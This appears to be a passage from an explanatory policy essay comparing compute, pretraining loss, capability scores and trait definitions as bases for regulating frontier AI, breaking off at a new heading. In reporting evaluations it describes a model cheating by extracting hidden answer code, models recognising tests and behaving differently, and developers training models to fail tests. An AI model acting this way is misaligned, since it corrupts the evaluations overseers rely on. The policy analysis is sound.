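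Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model above. Its own training takes 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a fortieth of what the large model took, but it may have acquired much of the large model's skill. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the EU adds the original model's compute, for a total of 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This rule works if one company made both models. A company that secretly distils a competitor's model through an ordinary customer account will not report it, and may not know how much compute the competitor used.

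### Why the same compute buys more ability each year

Compute is a moderately good guide to ability among models of the same type and age. Epoch AI found that the two are related closely enough to estimate one from the other. But its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP also includes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which pose quite different dangers from a model that can write software. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

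The relationship also changes over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much compute as it did the year before. The time it takes for the required compute to fall tenfold is

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Training a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years and 10<sup>24</sup> in about four. At the same price per chip, the cost would fall from $140 million to $14 million and then to $1.4 million. New York's law would cover the first developer to build such a model but not those who matched it two years later.

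As companies buy more chips, more models cross the threshold, so a regulator will want to raise it to keep the number manageable. But if the threshold marks the point at which models become dangerous, the regulator should lower it as efficiency improves, and no single revision can do both. The AI Act tells the Commission to adjust its threshold for technological change, and the Commission will have to decide whether it wants to find the few most advanced models or every model above a certain level of danger.

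Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made efficiency central to an early critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker pointed out that small new models often outperformed much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, beat Falcon 180B, which was less than a year older and had 22 times as many parameters. The difference in compute was smaller. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold change within a year would still quickly make a fixed threshold outdated.

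### Learning after pretraining

Newer training methods have weakened the link further. From 2018 to 2023, developers improved models mostly by increasing pretraining, so the number of training operations was a fair indicator of how much a model had learned. They have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

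An operation in reinforcement learning can teach a model much less than an operation in pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Late in pretraining, a model can learn about three bits of information from each token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right, which gives it at most one bit. That is about 30,000 times less information per token, or about three million times less on tasks that take a million tokens.

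Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess is that it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. If so, two models trained with the same total compute could be very different. One might have been trained only on general text, while a third of the other's compute might have gone to reinforcement learning on how to break into computers.

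A law can at least count the later stages. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pretraining for simplicity, but California's law includes reinforcement learning and other later changes by the developer. The EU also counts cumulative compute, but it treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original compute. For a model that took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, a third is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Another company could therefore use 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk, to teach that model to hack without taking on a provider's duties.

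Training compute does not include the computing power people use to run a model after training. With more of it, a model can work on a problem for longer or try it many times. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and a program can check each result. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, although its training compute has not changed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

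These weaknesses matter more for a cap than for a trigger, because officials can make exceptions to a trigger. As training becomes more efficient, developers could also build more capable models each year without exceeding a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such caps for the United States, China and other countries, but also proposes restricting research that could make training more efficient. Enforcing those restrictions would mean monitoring what scientists work on, which is much harder than counting chips.

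### Counting a company's money instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of these problems by regulating the company as a whole. They suggest a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Once a company qualified, its duties could cover everything it did, including models it used only internally, its protection against theft and how it ran its experiments. It could not escape these duties by training one model slightly below a threshold or by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

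Research spending is fairly easy to measure, because accountants already audit it for large companies. But a company could try to label research as customer service, or split into smaller firms. New York's law deals with splitting by combining the revenue of affiliated companies.

A spending threshold goes out of date too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending. A $1 billion threshold might not have covered Anthropic in 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers. The company now spends so far above that level that several much less advanced competitors could also exceed it.

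The $500 million revenue test in the state laws has the narrower purpose of sparing small firms the cost of writing a safety framework. But a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Both state laws would require it to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework. Research spending would be a better test because it would cover this laboratory at once.

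Neither kind of money test covers a small company that distils a powerful model for a few million dollars, so regulators would need other rules for cheap copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with new dangers, which they expect the largest developers to encounter first.

### Capping the compute spent on research

Some people who want to slow AI down would limit the total compute a laboratory may use for research, whatever models it makes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, argued for this in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), because companies that are only barred from training very capable models can keep running experiments and discovering better methods. Those discoveries accumulate into an overhang. A cap on research compute would slow the experiments too.

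*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that the government regulate how leading AI companies divide their compute. Each company would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. Under the rule, it could use only 50,000 to make its models more capable, a twelvefold cut, but it would still earn money from the chips serving customers.

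Limiting a share does not limit the total, however. If the laboratory's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, its 5% would reach 600,000 chips again in a little over two and a half years. A cap on the total would prevent that. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* for limits that officials can adjust as they learn more, such as variable-rate taxes or caps that rise at a rate officials can change.

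Whether the law set shares or a total, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as company employees. A laboratory could still pay a customer to generate training data on the "customer" chips, or train its next model on its conversations with the public, so the proposal would ban both. To discourage companies from disguising ordinary research as safety research, it would make them publish almost all the code and results from the safety share, so that competitors would benefit too. Even with this rule, the project assumes that research from the safety share would improve abilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effective research budget.

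Researchers can also find some improvements with small experiments or none, so a twelvefold cut in compute would slow progress by much less than a factor of twelve. The cut would also come at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project concedes that constant shares would delay progress mostly while models were still relatively weak. It would prefer the delay to come later, when the danger would be greater and more capable models could help with safety research. IFP, a Washington think tank, would push companies to move compute elsewhere only after seeing evidence that automated AI research had become dangerous.

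The project argues that a government could not use these limits to punish a company it disliked as easily as it could use rules based on experts' estimates of risk, because the same shares would apply to every leading company. It also claims that the United States could impose such limits with little preparation, but a critical comment on the AI Futures Project's blog disputes this on legal grounds. No existing federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs, so an agency that tried to cap them would probably need a new law from Congress.

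## Can a limit be set on how well a model predicts text?

Training compute is an input to a model, so a fixed limit on it permits better models each year as training becomes more efficient. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed using for shared safety standards, measures how well the model predicts text, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

### How to calculate the loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate its loss, a tester shows it text that it did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that really did come next:

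pretraining loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how loss is calculated. Suppose a model reads "I" and gives "really" a probability of 10%. It then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative natural logarithms (−ln) of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.0. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

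Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it. If the sender and receiver of a file both have a copy of the model, the sender can use its probabilities to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2, so a million tokens would fill about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 144 kilobytes at a loss of 0.80.

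Predicting text well requires skills such as arithmetic as well as knowledge of common phrases. If a document contains "17 × 24 =", a model that can multiply will assign almost all its probability to 408, while one that can't has to spread it over many numbers. This is why Pachocki thinks progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI.

### What Pachocki published and proposed

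OpenAI had previously kept its losses secret, and Pachocki admitted that publishing them would help competitors see where the company stood. The losses in the table are OpenAI's, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
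|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in ability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how models first conversed fluently, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and then produced results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

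Pachocki also expects models in that range to be harder to check and better at recognising when someone is testing them. Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes, developers would therefore agree, by the time anyone first uses such a model, on how to evaluate these models and look for flaws in their safety cases. They would also adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

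Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki also did not say in the essay who would judge whether a developer had complied.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare between companies. They do not show a tester what to do about a particular danger, whereas a test of hacking skill might. They also leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

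A model's loss, or prediction error, can't reach zero because even a perfect model couldn't predict some text, such as a list of coin tosses. On OpenAI's test, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. A limit of 0.70 might therefore be close to the best that pretraining can achieve, or far from it.

### Why the loss fell so quickly in 2026

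METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed OpenAI's figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis covered 13 models and fitted one straight line to the losses before February 2026 and another to those after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one.

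Cotra and colleagues discuss how to interpret this acceleration and what further data would help. The data come from one company, OpenAI, and one test set drawn from its own codebase. The loss also fell unevenly over the period covered by the slower line. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz points out that it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The slower line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, so that one early drop could account for all of it.

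The recent fall in loss may be another such drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI applied its accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months, and the loss would fall more slowly once it had used up this backlog. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

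Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and its chart may not correct for the change. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same text, a model with a loss of 0.91 would appear to have one of 0.96 without being any worse. At the old rate of progress, that error would hide about two years of improvement.

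Testing on code may also distort OpenAI's results, because recent models train on more code than older ones did. The available evidence suggests this matters less. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others.

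Tests of ability do not show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone explains the difference, a regulator who looks only at loss will think that progress has sped up far more than one who looks at test scores.

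### Counting tokens or counting bytes

Comparing models from two companies is harder than comparing models from one, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Short tokens are usually easier to predict. After "choco", for example, the next token is almost certainly "late". The average loss per token is therefore lower, even if the model is no better at predicting the text as a whole.

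Suppose two models read the same file of 1,000 bytes (a byte stores one letter of ordinary English text).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss (tokens × loss per token) | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte (total ÷ 1,000) | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Model A is the better predictor, since it compresses the file into less space, but Model B has the lower loss per token. A cap that required the loss per token to stay above 0.70 would therefore forbid Model B and allow Model A.

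Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this problem, because the file has 1,000 bytes however a developer splits it. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Davidmanheim still objected that other companies should not have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

The companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI's codebase is a poor choice because OpenAI's own models may be more familiar with how the company's programmers write. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The text would have to be new or secret, since a model can predict text it has trained on without being more capable. Ivanov avoided that problem by using only text from after the models finished training.

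### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people lose track of the process. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns, as Lorica reports, that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train models.

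A cap on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 almost alike, although o3 scores 22 points higher on a capability index.

Raschka's description of the stages of development helps explain this difference. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it to a task. Loss measures only the knowledge gained in pretraining. Patel (2026), who studies how to forecast models' performance, similarly finds that loss improves smoothly with compute but is only weakly related to the abilities people care about.

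Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He used loss per unit of text and release date to predict the capability index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

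If these rates held under a cap, closing a 22-point gap, like the one between GPT-4o and o3, would take a little over three years instead of about 20 months. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

The effect of a cap could be smaller, because developers would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It could be larger if reinforcement learning soon stops producing gains without better pretrained models. Historical data can't settle this, because developers improved both stages throughout the period.

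Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. That model could then help build still more capable systems despite the cap. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, since it can teach models to pursue goals their developers did not intend. A cap on pretraining might therefore shift work towards a stage that is harder to make safe.

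### How a developer could make its model look worse

Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit on loss, a company would want its most capable model to do badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still write software or design experiments using other words.

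An inspector would easily notice a missing letter, but a developer could do something less obvious. Suppose it programs its model to move a tenth of every sensible token's probability to nonsense tokens, which the company's software later throws away. The probability of each correct token falls to 90% of what it was, which adds about 0.11 to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of 0.79, and customers would notice no difference.

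This is like designing a cigarette to suit the smoking machine, and testing the same model again would not reveal it. Auditors would have to read the company's training code and examine its data. They could also try to reverse it by training the model a little more and measuring how far its loss fell. Larsen and colleagues call this elicitation, and it would easily recover the tenth of the probability that the developer had moved to nonsense tokens.

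Some changes would be harder to judge. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text, could have real advantages but also raise the official loss. A developer might also add data that worsens the model's predictions in a way that a little further training can't reverse. Either the auditors would have to decide what the developer intended, which would make the cap more like a standard, or the rule would have to specify which training methods count, which would require officials to anticipate new ones.

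Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, although a developer could easily make its model score worse on purpose on a particular set of texts. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rule over time. Such corrections can be slow, as they were for the American measure of computer speed and still are for Europe's ratings of plug-in hybrids.

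### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Under a cap on loss, researchers could continue to find better training methods, and these would build up into an overhang.

Suppose developers agree to a limit of 0.70 for one year. Without it, the loss would have fallen by 0.156, to about 0.54. With the limit, researchers find it harder to test their ideas, so they make only half as much progress. When the limit ends, they know how to reach 0.62. A large training run takes three or four months by the estimates gw cites, so the loss could fall by 0.08 in that time, about twice as fast as it had been falling before the limit.

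The world would still have gained time. It would have had a year without any model below 0.70, and even after the new training run the best model would be less advanced than without the cap. But people would have less time between one model and the next to notice problems. Someone might also steal the unused methods during the pause and give them to a company or country that had not agreed to the limit.

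Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. If companies must use fewer chips for research, they can move the chips back when the rule ends. If they must wait before releasing a model, they build up abilities that the public has not seen. A cap on loss creates less overhang than a cap on all abilities would, because developers could keep using improvements in later training as they found them.

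They therefore still favour a limit on loss, although they prefer other ways of slowing progress. An overhang makes the limit harmful only if the faster progress after it is lifted outweighs the time gained, and governments or companies might lift it gradually or never. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They also think a first agreement, even an incomplete one, would make it easier to limit other kinds of progress.

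In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that restricting models with certain abilities is fundamentally the wrong approach. If China stole the unused methods, the American companies would probably abandon the limit at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap research compute or, as a second choice, make companies wait before deploying new models.

Stein-Perlman also questions the condition for lifting the limit, which is strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Nobody knows how to obtain such evidence, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon. If that is right, developers who reached the limit would have to stay there indefinitely, lift it without good evidence, or accept a weaker milestone. Companies losing money because of the limit would have a strong reason to accept the weaker milestone. Pachocki's suggestion of a new kind of monitor does not remove this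 problem, because someone would still have to decide how reliable the monitor must be.

Stein-Perlman and Larsen's group agree about most of the weaknesses. They differ mainly on whether an imperfect limit would lead to better ones or take their place. The naval treaties offer some support for starting with an incomplete limit, since three of the countries that had agreed to limit the size of each cruiser later agreed to limit total tonnage too. But that took eight years, and loss could fall a long way in that time.

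### A cap or a trigger?

A developer can easily measure a model's loss, follow it during training and stop before it crosses a limit. Because loss improves smoothly with compute, the developer can also estimate the final loss before training starts. Outsiders would find loss much harder to measure because they would need access to the model as it was after pretraining, since later training changes the probabilities it gives to each token. Small errors also matter, because at the rate METR found for 2026, a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to a little over three weeks of progress.

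A company could easily game the measure if it only had to report a number, but would find it reasonably hard if competent auditors could inspect its code, data and models. A promise between companies would provide little protection against cheating if nobody were appointed to check it.

Loss is tied more closely to ability than compute is, because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as the size of the training run, as a METR employee, speaking personally, argued in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. But the link between loss and danger is much less certain than the one between speed and road deaths. Officials can compare thousands of crashes at different speeds, while nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed about OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a few models, not a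 measured boundary between safe and dangerous ones.

Loss would therefore work better as a trigger for testing than as a cap. Regulators could require outside testing for any model whose loss per byte falls below a set level or that scores highly on tests of dangerous skills. The second condition would cover o3, whose loss is ordinary. If a harmless model met either condition, its developer would have to get it tested but would not lose the whole training run, and so would have less reason to hide the model's true loss. A trigger would also create little overhang, because developers could use new methods as they found them, but it would not by itself provide the extra time that Pachocki wants.

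## Can tests of ability, or the speed of AI research, anchor rules?

Pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model learns in later training. A regulator could avoid that problem by testing the finished model. It would then have to decide whether to combine many tests into one general score or to test for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

### How one score combines many tests

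Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would be misleading, because a model that took only easy tests could beat a better model that took hard ones. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

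chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope shows how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The table gives the expected scores on two imaginary tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's ability | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
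| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 174 | 98.8% | 80% |
| 184 | 99.6% | 92% |

A program estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the results. It can then compare two models that took different tests, provided that other models took both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

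In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Scores this high are hard to measure because models at 174 and 184 would differ by less than one question in 100 on the easy test in the table. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests.

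The scores are also too imprecise for a strict cap. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 at 152, with a range of 149 to 157. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that range covers nearly seven months of progress.

A single overall score can also hide the skill that matters. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A cap of 165 on the overall score would have forbidden Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, although a regulator worried about AI building better AI might be more concerned about Fable 5.1, which scored higher on software engineering.

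### Measuring ability in hours

METR uses a score that is easier to picture, a model's "time horizon." This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks or estimates how long they would need, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length.

Suppose a model completes 86% of five-hour tasks, 65% of 20-hour tasks and 50% of 40-hour tasks. Its time horizon at a 50% success rate is 40 hours, or about a working week. The model may finish a 40-hour task in minutes, but an employer could not rely on it because it fails half the time. At an 80% success rate, its horizon would be only about eight hours.

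METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

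Most of the human times behind the new results are estimates, because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. If two specialists each attempted 50 week-long tasks, they would need 4,000 hours, which would cost $600,000 at $150 an hour. At the current rate of progress, the tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later, so timing people on them would cost $6 million and each attempt would take ten weeks.

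Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count cheating as a failure, which lowers the score of a model clever enough to find the hidden code, or as a success, which rewards a skill the task was not meant to measure.

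### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Both scores rely heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because developers can easily reward success. The scores may therefore rise faster than ability at work where success is harder to define, such as choosing a line of research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of them concentrated in mathematics and programming. On the fourth, which showed no acceleration, models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

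METR has started to test judgement directly. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong tested six models on real work from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index.

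The gap between forecasts based on tests and AI's performance on real work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's results with records of real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal puts the real lengths at about 16 minutes and nine minutes. Vague instructions or missing background, rather than a lack of skill, could explain some of this gap, but a regulator who relied on the forecasts would greatly overestimate how much research AI can do alone.

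### Tests for a particular danger

Developers also test for specific dangerous skills, because a regulator worried about biological weapons has little interest in how well a model proves theorems. They may start by asking the model specialists' questions about laboratory work. If it does well, they can run something like a drug trial. They give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, and experts grade the plans each group produces.

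Suppose 10 of 20 volunteers with the model produce a workable plan, compared with 5 of 20 without it. The model seems to double the success rate, but chance alone would typically make two groups of this size differ by about three successful plans. A written plan is also only a proxy for the ability to carry it out, which nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to do.

The leading developers have written safety frameworks that use such tests as triggers. When a model reaches a stated level of dangerous skill, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on its answers and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic added such safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help with biological weapons, though it had not established this. The trigger let Anthropic release the model with extra security and some wrongly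 blocked conversations, whereas a cap would have kept it off the market because of the same doubt.

Tests of ability track potential harm more directly than compute or pretraining loss does. A model that can guide a novice through a dangerous experiment is dangerous whether its developer used 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train it. But a test shows only the least a model can do, because better instructions, extra tools or more attempts may reveal more.

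Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time. A tester who tries 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who tries 200 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if no engineer programmed them to. As with pretraining loss, a developer would want a low score on any test where a high score brought costly duties. It could train a model to refuse or fail the test. Outside testers therefore need versions without those refusals and, like auditors of loss, the right to train the model further. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version with fewer restrictions, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

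### When safety depends on what a model cannot do

Part of companies' case that their models are safe is that the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence did not support it. For example, a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence that the model could not do the research.

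In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, again mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

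This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve, and the tests behind it are becoming less informative. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026). A high score on a saturated test cannot show how far a model has passed the threshold. A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability would have to make a case for its safeguards, as British oil operators do for theirs.

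### Limits relative to human ability

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence based on how AI compares with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Constantin, they also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure but do not give a number.

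Any numerical limit would need a definition of human ability. Researchers could give people and models the same tests and score both on one scale, but the comparison would differ for each skill. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, so a human-level limit on a machine's best skill would forbid calculators. A limit on average skill would allow a model with superhuman hacking ability if its poor judgement about research lowered the average enough.

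A limit based on human ability also depends on whether that ability includes help from AI. If it does, better models would make people more capable, which would raise the limit and allow still better models. The American limit on computer exports rose in a similar way as ordinary computers improved.

### Bans defined by traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies on descriptions instead of a score. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

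A ban on AI systems with a particular trait is harder to escape by adjusting one measurement, but someone must decide whether a system has the trait, and most abilities come in degrees. If a law banned AI that can improve AI software, for example, a court could find that it covered Anthropic's current models, which already write most of the company's code. The magazine Reason made this kind of objection in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). People who want development to pause may see that breadth as an advantage, but a law meant to stop only future systems would need a clearer boundary.

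In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban also needs a boundary. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, is dangerous and may soon be possible. But there is no obvious point at which routine help becomes recursive self-improvement.

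### How fast is AI research going?

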